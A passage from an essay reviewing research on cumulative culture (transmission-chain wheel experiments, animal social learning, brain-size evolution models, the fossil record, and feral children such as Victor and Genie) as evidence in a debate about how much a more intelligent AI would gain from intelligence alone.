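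They then ran a second experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022). Each person received only partial or degraded information from the one before, but speed and understanding still rose, and the designs grew more alike over the generations. Osiurak and colleagues take this as a sign that people filled the gaps by reasoning. But the designs would also grow more alike if people simply kept whatever rolled fastest, because the fastest wheels resemble one another.

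A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They tested understanding with the original ten pairs of wheels, without the "no difference" option, and also graded the theories that people wrote. Test scores were unrelated to wheel speed, but people who wrote better theories had built faster wheels. They concluded that the test was flawed because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The theories improved from the first generation to the fourth, then got worse in the fifth, probably because people in that generation knew that nobody would read theirs.

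All three laboratories found that the wheel got faster along the chain. They disagreed about whether understanding also increased, largely because they measured it differently. The two that found an increase could not tell whether better understanding led to better wheels or handling better wheels improved understanding.

### Taking the understanding away

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested what understanding contributes by varying it among 900 people online, 450 in each of two experiments. One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group moved four sliders and saw only a payment. The payment followed the same rules as the wheel's speed, but nobody told this group about a wheel. A third group had the same sliders, but a computer had randomly assigned a fixed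 payment to each setting, so there was no rule to discover.

Payments rose from one generation to the next in all three groups. In the first experiment, they rose by about 1.3 pence a generation where there was nothing to understand, and by about 1.6 pence for people whose sliders followed the wheel's rules. So a chain of people can improve something that none of them could understand.

Understanding still helped. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed a rule earned about 11 pence more per attempt, out of a possible 40, than those whose sliders did not. Part of this advantage was luck, because people like to begin with symmetrical settings, and a symmetrical wheel with equal weights always rolls, whereas many lopsided ones do not move at all. The second experiment removed this source of luck by making one weight twice as heavy as the others and asking for the slowest wheel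 that still rolled. The advantage shrank to about 4 pence, and people gained most of it in the first three generations. After that, a rough idea of how the wheel worked was no longer accurate enough, because the best settings were close to ones where the wheel stood still.

People who knew they were working with a wheel did no better than those who had only sliders. This counts against Osiurak and Reynaud's view that a special ability for reasoning about physical objects drives technology, and mildly supports the view that general intelligence does. Osiurak and Reynaud could still be right if the wheel was too simple or too strange to bring out that ability, but Osiurak's own group had used the same wheel to argue that the ability matters.

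A simple calculation shows how improvement works without understanding. Suppose that somebody tries *n* settings at random and keeps the best. On average, that setting will be better than a share

*n* / (*n* + 1)

of all the settings. Five attempts give a setting better than about 83% of the others, the 25 attempts of a whole chain give 96%, and 250 attempts give 99.6%. The real chains did worse, because each person saw only the previous person's last two settings, which were not always the best. Progress is quick at first and then slows down, however many people join the chain.

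The result depends on the number of attempts, not the number of people. One person with 25 attempts and a good memory would do as well as a chain of five people. Human groups need many generations for this kind of improvement because each person has time for only a few attempts. A machine that could make its attempts quickly would not need a population. But its speed would help little where each attempt takes a season or a lifetime, as with a new crop or a food that poisons people slowly.

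The wheel experiments also made copying unusually easy, since anyone could reproduce a predecessor's wheel by entering four numbers. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* reviews evidence that people need causal understanding even to reproduce someone else's use of a tool. If so, the experiments measured how much understanding helps people improve a technique, but not how much it helps them learn one.

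### Bow makers and swordsmiths

A hunting bow has many more features that affect its performance than the wheel does, and changing one can make another worse. For example, adjusting the bowstring to make the arrow fly faster may also make the bow vibrate more. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, how a bow's features affect how well it works.

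The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. Older men did not know measurably more than younger ones. No individuals stood out either, although earlier reports had said the Hadza regard certain men as especially skilled or knowledgeable.

Boyd thought the results showed how a complex technology could evolve with only partial understanding. Harris agreed that complete understanding was unnecessary, but he added in SpaceWar's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* that some key features of Hadza weapons were more likely to be accompanied by causal knowledge. Pinker could accept that too, since he never claimed that foragers know everything about their tools. The finding about age would be harder for him to accept, because he explains hunters' long apprenticeship by the knowledge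 it gives them. But a bow maker may have skill that his answers to questions don't reveal, much as the people in Gothenburg who built the fastest wheels did no better on the test.

People can also hold a false theory that works. Japanese swordsmiths followed a long series of steps to make blades both strong and sharp, but nobody had a detailed account of the physics and chemistry until the twentieth century. In *Analogy as a catalyst for cumulative cultural evolution*, Brand, Mesoudi and Smaldino point out that the smiths surrounded the steps with myths and folk beliefs, which helped them remember and repeat the procedure accurately. In their view, causal understanding comes in degrees, and even an explanation based on a flawed analogy is still a causal explanation.

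A false theory becomes a handicap when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has learned a technique without the reasons for it can keep using it only while the materials and conditions stay the same. If the usual wood runs out, for example, she needs to know why it was suitable to choose a substitute.

### What other animals can pass on

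If improvement can happen without understanding, it is puzzling that other animals do so little of it. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues published an experiment with a puzzle box that had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. Sliding a door released the first reward. The second required pressing a button and sliding the door further, and the third also required turning a dial.

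Each group of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours. Of the 33 chimpanzees in these groups, one reached the third stage and another four reached the second. After 53 hours, none of the capuchin monkeys had reached the third stage, and only two had reached the second. Children of three and four had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

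The children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. The apes and monkeys did hardly any of this. This supports Tomasello's view that social skills made the difference, though the children also had language, whose effect is hard to separate from that of their social skills. The animals may also have had little desire to go on, since they could already get food at the first stage. Singh and colleagues mention a proposal that humans accumulate culture partly because they are unusually willing to give up a method that works for a better one.

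The psychologist Claudio Tennie, with Tomasello and Josep Call, gave a broader explanation in 2009. He thinks that apes copy only what they could have invented by themselves. Seeing another ape use a stick may prompt a chimpanzee to use one, but only in ways she might have worked out alone, so techniques cannot accumulate. Tennie's group tested this by giving captive apes the materials for a behaviour known from the wild without demonstrating it. Some chimpanzees, for example, began to scoop up floating algae with sticks, as wild chimpanzees do.

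Nut-cracking has been harder for Tennie to explain. Kathelijne Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones for a group of wild chimpanzees in Guinea that does not crack nuts, and none of them started.

Two experiments from 2024 challenged his claim directly. Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one, which uncovered sugar solution. The first push brought no reward. Colonies had the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first push as well. Of 15 untrained bees that each spent time with a trained one, 5 learned both steps, although they were never rewarded for the first.

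Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. None of them managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

These results are strong evidence against Tennie's claim in its general form, unless the animals would have found the solutions with more time. They had only a few weeks or months, and a solution that nobody finds in a season might still turn up once in a century. Because humans supplied the invention in both cases, the experiments show that these animals can keep a technique that is beyond them, but not that they can add to it, whereas Derex and colleagues' students could do both.

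A few animals do seem to build on what they learn from others. In an experiment that Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro reported in 2017, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and an untrained bird repeatedly replaced the more experienced one. Over five generations, the routes became more direct than those of birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. In 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the genes and tools of chimpanzee populations across Africa. Populations that used sets of several tools tended to share ancestry through past migration, which suggests that the most complex techniques arose rarely and spread with the animals that knew them.

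### Culture that does not stop

The pigeons' improvement had a limit, because no route home is shorter than a straight line. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in a 2024 paper that limits of this kind are what separate animal culture from human culture. They think that accumulation and accurate transmission are fairly common in nature. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a little of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and ants have handed down this crop for millions of years. The usual view, found for example in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, is that the ability to accumulate improvements is among the main things that set humans apart.

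Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is unusual in being open-ended. Animal traditions may improve for a while but then run out of possibilities, whereas nobody can see an end to what people might invent. They suggest that the reason lies in how people plan. Someone making breakfast can pursue smaller goals, such as finding a pan and lighting the stove, while keeping the meal in mind. Other animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of this kind.

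A limit on how many steps an animal can learn in sequence would severely restrict its culture. If an animal has ten basic actions and can learn techniques of at most two steps, its descendants have only 100 two-step techniques to discover, however faithfully they copy one another. There are ten billion possible ten-step techniques.

Comparisons between species support part of this. Brand and colleagues cite a review of 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, in which some species needed thousands of trials to recognise a sequence of two stimuli. People usually learn arbitrary sequences of five to ten stimuli after seeing them once or twice. In another study, children learned such sequences by watching, while orangutans could learn them only by trial and error. Brand and colleagues think that simple words helped early humans to overcome the limit on learning sequences, because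 a familiar label can stand for a whole string of actions. For example, sailors still remember how to tie a bowline by thinking of a rabbit that comes out of its burrow, runs round a tree and goes back down.

Morgan and Feldman's proposal also limits what the wheel experiments can show. The students were all searching for the best of a fixed set of wheels, which is closer to the pigeons' task than to inventing the wheel. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended culture may depend on finding new uses for old solutions and combining elements from different fields, and that creating something new may take more reasoning than making small improvements. Högberg and colleagues say more bluntly that an experiment that leaves no room for invention cannot test it. An older experiment on basket-making, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, comes a little closer to testing invention.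 It credits causal reasoning with enabling people who had never made a basket to plan and build one at the first attempt.

If a culture is either open-ended or not, an AI could not be more open-ended than people are, which would support the view that the gain from culture can be had only once. But if open-endedness comes from handling longer plans with more layers, an AI that could keep track of thousands of steps might reach inventions that no person could hold in her head. People already get around their own limits by writing plans down and dividing the work, so the AI's advantage would be avoiding the delays and misunderstandings of a large team.

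### What a better mind would add

These experiments support the objection. Chains of ordinary people improved a device they understood badly, and in one experiment they improved something that could not be understood at all. Bees and chimpanzees can keep a technique they failed to invent. A group can therefore be more capable than any member's understanding would allow, and comparing an AI's intelligence with one person's leaves out part of what the AI would face.

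Understanding stopped helping in the second of Saral and colleagues' experiments because people's ideas about the wheel were too crude to predict the effect of a small change. That is a limit of human minds, and nothing suggests that it would apply to a mind with more precise ideas. The computer that simulated the wheel could have calculated the speed of all 20,736 versions and picked the best without testing any on a track, so complete understanding of the wheel made cultural accumulation unnecessary.

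Nobody has a complete model of how a hunting bow works, so an AI would still need to test bows in the world, as it would medicines. Even for people, it is uncertain how much understanding adds. Understanding was worth 11 pence in one version of a game and 4 pence in another, and no experiment has yet measured its value for a technology that took generations to develop.

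## Whether bigger brains or richer culture came first in human evolution

The people who built wheels and baskets in these experiments already had modern brains, so the results can't show how those brains evolved. If brains grew first and culture followed, human history gives some support to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the source of human power. If culture came first and brains grew to cope with it, human history supports their opponents. Many anthropologists think each drove the other, but they disagree about what started the process and what kept it going.

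### How genes and culture change each other

In gene-culture coevolution, genetic and cultural change each alter the selection pressures on the other. Milk drinking is the standard example. Babies digest milk with the enzyme lactase, which most mammals stop making after weaning. When people began to keep herds, adults who still made lactase could live partly on milk, which gave other adults stomach aches. They left more children, so the trait spread, and herding became more worthwhile because more people could drink the milk. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, notes that the trait evolved alongside herding in several separate populations, which makes coincidence unlikely.

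Drinking milk changed one detail of digestion, and Key doubts that any population depended on milk entirely. Cooking may have changed much more. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, attributes people's short colons, small stomachs, weak jaws and tiny teeth to fire and cooking, which each generation learned from the one before. As bodies adapted to softer food, people depended more on knowing how to prepare it. A smaller gut uses less energy, and in 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that the energy saved helped fuel a larger brain.

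The dates fit this story less well. According to Key, guts were already smaller by about 1.8 million years ago, but the earliest convincing evidence of cooking is only about 780,000 years old. Either people cooked for a million years without leaving clear traces, or something else shrank the gut first, such as eating more meat or cutting and pounding food with stone tools. People probably learned those habits from one another too, so the case for coevolution still holds, but nobody knows which habit started it.

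### Henrich's account and the start-up problem

In his 2016 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich described a feedback between know-how and brain size. As know-how about cooking, hunting and toolmaking built up, individuals who could learn and remember more of it left more children, so brains grew. People with bigger brains could keep and add to more know-how, which made a big brain more valuable still.

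How this feedback started is harder to explain. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that learns only by its own efforts soon reaches the point where a bigger brain wouldn't help it enough to justify the extra food. Beyond that point, a bigger brain is useful only if the animal can learn from a stock of know-how held by others, but a species with small brains has trouble building up such a stock. Henrich calls this the start-up problem and thinks it has kept most species, including dolphins, from becoming cultural in the human way.

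Henrich's solution is that human ancestors came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands for tools, and made it easier to find tools that others had dropped and to watch others at work. Predators forced them into larger groups, which gave each learner more individuals to copy. In a large group, a male might do better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival, and such bonds gave children more relatives to feed and teach them. With this help, mothers could raise children whose large brains took years to grow. Henrich admits that this is speculative. Captive chimpanzees offer some evidence, since they spend more time on the ground than wild ones and make more tools. But they also have regular meals, spare time and human company, which could also explain the difference.

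The fossil record fits the beginning of the story. Key cites footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania which show that hominins, the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, walked upright 3.66 million years ago. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, from a time when hominin brains were still not much larger than a chimpanzee's. But life on the ground can't have been enough by itself, because baboons also live there in large groups among predators. The difference may be partly that baboons walk on all fours and partly that they started with smaller brains than apes have. If their smaller brains were part of the reason, brains mattered from the beginning.

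Henrich nevertheless claims in a 2023 article that a change in ecological conditions started the process well over a million years ago "without any leading genetic modifications". He takes the abilities of the great apes as his starting point, and argues that an animal with those abilities didn't first need a new mutation for language or rationality.

### A model of brains that grow to hold knowledge

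Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea by computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that brains grew chiefly because larger ones could store and manage more learned knowledge, much of it from others. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that know nothing. Each animal inherits its brain size from its parent, with occasional mutations. It also inherits a tendency to learn from others or alone, a tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and some skill at picking the adults who know most.

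Let *b* be an animal's brain size and *a* its useful knowledge, which can never exceed *b*. An animal that learns alone acquires *ζb* on average, where *ζ* measures how good the species is at solitary learning. An animal that copies acquires *τ* times what its teacher knows, where *τ* is the transmission fidelity. Its chance of dying before it can reproduce is

*d* = (*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−*λa*/*b*),

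where *λ* measures how much knowledge helps survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If *λ* is 1 and it fills its brain, the risk drops to about 9%. An animal with an empty brain of size 100 is certain to die. Knowledge can also bring an animal more offspring than its neighbours have, and it lets the whole group support more members.

These rules reproduce the start-up problem. Suppose that all the animals have equal brains and learn alone, so that a typical parent knows *ζb*. A child that copies its parent gets *τζb*, which is less than it could have learned alone unless copying is perfect. Copying an exceptional adult can be better. If the best-informed adult knows 25% more than the average, copying her beats learning alone once *τ* exceeds 0.8. But newborns in the simulation can copy only their parents, and the habit of seeking out other teachers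 has to evolve separately.

Muthukrishna and colleagues ran each simulation for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since humans and chimpanzees separated. They counted a simulated species as having cumulative culture if one of its members would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone. Few species met this standard. When every animal began as a copier, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded about 0.85. Copying had to be almost perfect if the animals began as solitary learners, which is closer to the truth. They acknowledge that they deliberately made things hard for social learners, which may exaggerate this result.

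Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain. Solitary learning had to work well, but not so well that nobody needed to copy. Offspring had to be spread fairly evenly among parents. When the best-informed animals had nearly all the young, large-brained solitary learners took over quickly, and the population lost the variation from which better copiers might have evolved. Such populations often died out.

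In the evolutionary path that Muthukrishna and colleagues simulate, bigger brains come before richer culture. They evolve because they help animals learn alone, and these animals build up a stock of knowledge worth copying. Copiers then spread because they get the knowledge without having to work it out, and average brain size falls for a while. It rises again as knowledge accumulates. The simulation therefore predicts that species like ours had inventive ancestors. This fits Henrich's account if chimpanzee-like intelligence was inventive enough, but it leaves less room for culture to have started the process alone.

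Muthukrishna and colleagues checked the model by comparing its correlations across simulated species with those other researchers had found across primates.

| Relationship | Simulated species that rely mainly on social learning | Real primates |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and amount of social learning | 0.72 | 0.69 (0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry) |
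| Brain size and length of the juvenile period | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of the juvenile period | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The group-size result is the most impressive, because no rule in the simulation directly ties brain size to group size. The correlation between them was much weaker among simulated species that learned mostly alone. That would explain why researchers find it in primates but not in hoofed animals or carnivores, which show less social learning. The figures for the juvenile period fit badly, but the comparison is loose because the simulation records only whether an animal goes through a second round of copying, not how many years it takes to grow up.

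The match gives the theory modest support. Muthukrishna and colleagues did not tune the simulation to the primate data, but the correlations depend on the range of conditions they chose to simulate. They also fixed how accurately each species copies, although better copying is one of the things the theory should explain. Finally, they assumed that a bigger brain is always better at solitary learning, even if it grew because of culture. If that assumption is right, culture made individual humans more intelligent, and Henrich's history is compatible with a person being cleverer than a chimpanzee.

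### Social and ecological theories

The best-known rival is the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar set out in the 1990s. On this theory, brains grew because an animal in a large group has to keep track of its companions, work with some and outwit others. Theorists have modelled several versions, including an arms race between cooperators and cheats, and a competition in which males learn ever better strategies for winning mates.

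*Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, a study of the feedback between brains and culture, argues that the social theories need not conflict with the cultural one. Any skill could drive the feedback, whether toolmaking or scheming, as long as it is mentally demanding, needs accurate copying and brings more offspring. The social theories would then describe what animals used their brains for, and the cultural theory would describe how they acquired the skills.

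Ecological theories hold that brains grew because finding food was difficult. Key reports that, among humans living in the several hundred thousand years before our own species became widespread, those on steppes and grasslands had larger brains, and that researchers have linked this to the difficulty of hunting large animals there. This may not contradict Muthukrishna and colleagues' finding that rich surroundings favour big brains, because "rich" in their model means that knowledge brings large benefits, and a plain full of large animals might reward a skilled hunter more than a forest full of fruit would.

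In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner compared social and ecological explanations of human brain size within one model. It follows a female who divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy at a rate estimated from real people, but it also holds the skills she uses to get food. She may face a problem alone, with a partner, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the modellers searched for the mixture of problems that produced adult brain and body sizes closest to the real ones. For *Homo sapiens*, this was 60% alone, 30% with a partner and 10% with a partner against another pair. For Neanderthals, it was 80% alone and 20% with a partner.

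Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but human-sized brains and bodies were not stable under it because they needed too much energy. Cooperation made brains smaller, since an individual could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own.

The percentages are settings that make the model match adult brain size and adult body size, not a record of how ancient people spent their days. A good match to those two measurements is therefore not very surprising. The model also reproduces much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence, which is better evidence because the search for percentages did not use that timing.

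The result also counts less against culture than it appears to. In the model, hard ecological problems produced human-sized brains only if someone who already knew a lot could still improve her food supply by learning more. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, suggests that culture could have had this effect, because a society with accumulated knowledge gives its skilled members more to learn. The model contains no culture, so this is only an interpretation.

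González-Forero's 2024 revision followed evolution step by step, whereas the earlier version had calculated only its endpoint. The revision led to the odd conclusion that larger brains were a by-product. In the model, every female has the same chance of survival and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles, so natural selection acts directly only on follicle number. Brains grew larger because the genetic changes that enlarged them also gave females more follicles later in life. This link arose only when food was difficult to get and learning continued to bring benefits.

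This conclusion partly follows from González-Forero's assumption that brains have no direct effect on survival or fertility. It is still reasonable to say that large brains spread because, by bringing in food, they helped mothers have more children. The revision adds that, at least in a model, a human-sized brain could evolve without any special selection for cleverness.

The later comparison with fossils found several mismatches. If each step of the simulation represents 11,500 years, simulated Neanderthals evolved from a small-brained ancestor to their full brain size within about 1.1 million years, which is much too fast. The simulated brain size of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling near the right value. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles regard the model as a first trial of a method, and propose to run many versions and discard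 those that fit worst. They think this would be better than looking for correlations, because a correlation between brain size and group size might mean only that animals whose brains grew for some other reason could then live in larger groups.

### The record of skulls and stones

Toolmaking clearly came before large brains. Key has estimated from the spacing of known sites that hominins were striking flakes from stone about 3.9 million years ago, although he warns that the figure is over-precise. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the African record of the Oldowan, a tradition of simple flakes that began around 2.9 million years ago. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the skill. Small-brained hominins may therefore have handed it down for more than a million years. But the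 record could also look continuous if some groups lost the technique and it was easy enough to reinvent.

Hominin brains tripled in size over about four million years. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles put the brain of *Homo habilis* at roughly 500 to 800 cubic centimetres and that of Asian *Homo erectus* at around 1,000 grams. *Homo heidelbergensis* had its typical brain size by about 600,000 years ago. Early Neanderthals from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 400,000 years old, had brains of similar size, averaging 1,241 cubic centimetres. Several Neanderthals from the last 100,000 years had brains of between 1,600 and 1,700 cubic centimetres.

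Researchers used to disagree about whether this growth was gradual or came in bursts when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls, accounting for body mass, date and the relationships between species. They repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data because many of the dates, body masses and species labels are uncertain. They found that, relative to body size, brains grew gradually within species, faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports accelerating growth.

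Feedback would produce acceleration, because each gain makes the next one more valuable. But Püschel and colleagues point out that the feedback could be between brain size and any of culture, social life, technology or language, so the pattern doesn't favour Henrich over Dunbar.

Cumulative culture is much harder to date than brain size. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault's 2024 study of the complexity of stone tools over 3.3 million years is the main attempt to find when it began. Key cites their conclusion that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then, people were making stone tools that modern volunteers find very hard to learn by watching, and fixing stone points to wooden shafts. *Late Acheulian stone-working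 by the riverbank* suggests that handaxes like those from Jaljulia in Israel, from which the makers had struck a carefully prepared flake, are also evidence of cumulative culture.

If these dates are right, brains had already grown most of the way from chimpanzee size to modern size before cumulative culture becomes visible. This is the best evidence for the view that brains came first. It conflicts with Henrich's date of well over a million years ago, unless the early stages of accumulation left no trace in stone, which may well be the case. A group that had learned over generations how to soak a poisonous root or follow an antelope would leave the same flakes as one that had not. The tools therefore show only the latest date by which cumulative culture had begun.

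The answer also depends on how cumulative culture is defined. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* quotes a loose definition, under which culture is cumulative if innovations keep adding to a group's repertoire. By that definition, the appearance of handaxes about 1.75 million years ago could reasonably be seen as a sign of accumulation. The later dates depend on something closer to the usual, stricter definition. Social learning without accumulation is older than any large brain, since chimpanzees do it too.

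Neanderthals had larger brains than ours but disappeared, which is a problem for anyone who equates brains with power. One possible reason is that they solved fewer of their problems with partners. González-Forero and Gardner put the share of problem-solving done this way, in cooperation or competition between groups, at 40% for *Homo sapiens* and 20% for Neanderthals. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no direct evidence for these figures but find them consistent with signs that modern humans built larger social networks. The comparison shows only that larger brains didn't guarantee success, because brain volume is a rough guide to ability and Neanderthals may have died out for reasons unrelated to either brains or culture.

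Human brains have also become smaller over the last 10,000 years or so, while culture has grown faster than ever, so Henrich's feedback evidently stopped working in its original form. Muthukrishna and colleagues think that once brains could hardly get any larger, partly because of the difficulty of childbirth, people kept adding to knowledge by dividing it among specialists and spending longer in education.

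Some questions about which came first may never have an answer. Key's best example is a small projection on one of the bones of the palm, which stabilises the hand when a person grips something heavy. The oldest known hominin example is 1.42 million years old, and large handaxes appeared a few hundred thousand years earlier. The projection may have made such tools practical, or using them may have favoured people who had it. Very few hand bones survive from the period, so one new fossil could change the apparent order. No DNA survives from the relevant populations either, and archaeologists are often unsure which species made a particular set of tools.

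### A mind that does not have to evolve

Whether bigger brains or richer culture came first matters much less if each caused the other. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, if brains stop growing, knowledge can't rise above brain size, *b*, however well the animals copy. If copying stops, each animal knows only about *ζb*, the amount it can learn alone, however long the species lasts. Human brains could not have grown to their present size to hold knowledge that did not yet exist, and that knowledge could not have accumulated without brains able to hold it. We can infer little from a small early lead by either about how much each contributed, so we can't use it to determine how much a better mind would add today.

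A machine avoids most of what made the process slow. It begins with the written record, so it has no start-up problem. Evolution could enlarge a brain only if the enlargement led almost at once to more surviving offspring, whereas a company can spend years building a large system before it earns anything. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite artificial neural networks as evidence that size matters, since adding connections to a network of a given design has greatly improved performance. Engineers can add those connections in months, without the limit that the birth canal places on human brains. For those who expect a takeover, the most useful lesson of the human case is that a feedback between capacity and knowledge that took two million years could run much faster in machines.

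But the start-up problem has a counterpart when a learner has nothing left to copy. In the model, an animal with a larger brain than its teachers' can't fill the extra space by copying them, so it has to fill it by learning on its own. An AI that had learned everything people know would be in the same position, and more capacity would help it only if it led to discoveries. Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed that solitary learning improves in proportion to brain size. Skulls and stone tools can't show whether that holds for minds larger than a human's.

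## What children deprived of language and company can and cannot do

A child who grows up without company has nobody to copy, so both sides of the dispute treat such children as examples of a human brain without culture. Objectors such as Chollet point to how little these children can do. Defenders can reply that what the children learn once they have teachers is a sign of how much the brain contributes. Both arguments depend on isolation removing culture while leaving the brain intact, which is doubtful.

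### Victor of Aveyron

Around 1799, three hunters in the woods of La Caune in southern France caught a naked boy of eleven or twelve as he climbed a tree to escape them. He ran away, spent the winter in the hills and then walked into a house near Saint-Sernin. The authorities sent him to Paris, where the physician Jean Itard named him Victor and tried for several years to educate him. Most of what we know about him comes from Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806, collected in *Mémoire et Rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron*.

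Local people had seen the boy naked in the woods more than five years before. Itard thought he must already have been there for two years by then to be so used to the life, and so had been alone for about seven years, since he was four or five.

The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel examined Victor in Paris and reported that the boy's eyes wandered without settling on anything, that he ignored even the loudest noises, and that he could not open a door or climb on a chair to reach food. Pinel compared him with children in the Bicêtre hospital and judged him an incurable "idiot", then a medical term. Itard disagreed. He thought Victor was like a child of ten or twelve months who also had years of bad habits to overcome.

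Victor was quick at practical tasks. Within six weeks of entering society he could shell beans, throw out the mouldy ones, put the rest on to boil and feed the fire with the empty pods. He also made himself understood without words. When he wanted a ride, he led somebody to the wheelbarrow and put the handles in their hands, and when visitors bored him he gave them their hats and gloves. Itard once ruffled his own hair to see what would happen, and Victor fetched him a comb.

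Victor found words much harder. Itard spelled *lait* (milk) with metal letters and taught him to arrange them before he got his cup. A week later, Victor pocketed the four letters before an outing and laid them out at a house where he usually had milk. Itard was delighted, but he later noticed that Victor spelled the word only when milk was already on its way. He once served breakfast late, and another time locked the cup away mid-meal, but Victor did not ask for the milk either time. Itard concluded that Victor spelled the word as a ritual before drinking rather than to ask for milk.

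Itard started again with labels on simple objects, such as a pen and a key. Victor learned to read a label and fetch the object from another room, at first running to get there before he forgot the word. But he thought each name belonged to one particular thing. When Itard asked for a book, Victor ignored all those in the study until Itard produced one exactly like the book in Victor's own room. He then applied names too broadly, treating a newspaper as a book and bringing a razor when asked for a knife. Eventually he used written words to ask for things and to follow instructions. He also solved some problems by himself. When a piece of chalk was too small for his fingers, he made a holder from an old larding needle and a few turns of thread.

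Victor never learned to speak. He could say *lait* and *Oh Dieu*, but did not use them to communicate. In 1806 Itard concluded that his education would always be incomplete. Itard still thought the case proved that humans without society are inferior to many animals, and that human superiority comes from civilisation.

### Genie

The best-known modern case is a Californian girl, born in 1957, whom researchers called Genie. From the age of about 20 months, she lived in a locked room, where her father usually strapped her to a child's toilet or tied her in a crib. He let nobody interact with her and left her severely malnourished. When the authorities found her in November 1970, she was 13 years and 7 months old and had not learned a first language. The linguist Susan Curtiss studied her over the next few years and published the main account in 1977.

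Genie learned many words and combined them to say what she wanted, as in "applesauce buy store". According to Curtiss, she did not master pronouns, auxiliary verbs or the way English forms questions. She used her new words to describe how her father had beaten her with a piece of wood, so she had kept memories from a time when she could hardly have put them into words. On some nonverbal tests, such as recognising a face from a few patches of light and shade, she did at least as well as normal adults.

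Genie's good spatial abilities and poor grammar made her a standard example of what deprivation damages and what it spares. But a later review, *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), found serious discrepancies between the published accounts of her language, so it is unclear how much grammar she learned.

### Why these cases prove little

Nobody knows what Victor or Genie would have been like with an ordinary childhood. Some people told Itard that Victor was a disabled child whose parents had recently abandoned him. Itard pointed to Victor's 23 scars, his dislike of clothes and beds, and his habit of sniffing everything, but these show at most that Victor had lived in the woods, not what he was like when he went there.

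Abandoned children are not a random sample, because parents may be more likely to abandon a disabled child. If 2% of children had a serious mental disability and parents were 20 times as likely to abandon them as other children, about 29% of abandoned children would have been disabled beforehand. These figures are invented, and they ignore the fact that a disabled child would be less likely to survive alone. A hunting party led by King George I of Great Britain found another famous wild child, Peter, near Hamelin in 1725. He never learned to talk either, and some modern writers suspect that he had a rare genetic disorder.

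The same uncertainty exists about Genie. Her father isolated her after a doctor suggested that she might be mentally disabled. The psychiatrist Jay Shurley recorded her sleep and found unusually many brain waves of a kind common in people with intellectual disabilities, and he believed she had been disabled from birth. Curtiss disagreed because Genie's mental age rose by about a year for every year after her rescue, which Curtiss would not expect of somebody born with a severe disability. This argument is reasonable but can't rule out a milder disability.

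Both children suffered much more than a lack of culture. Genie was starved and beaten. Victor had a scar across his throat, and Itard thought somebody had tried to kill him. Injury, hunger and terror can all harm a child's development.

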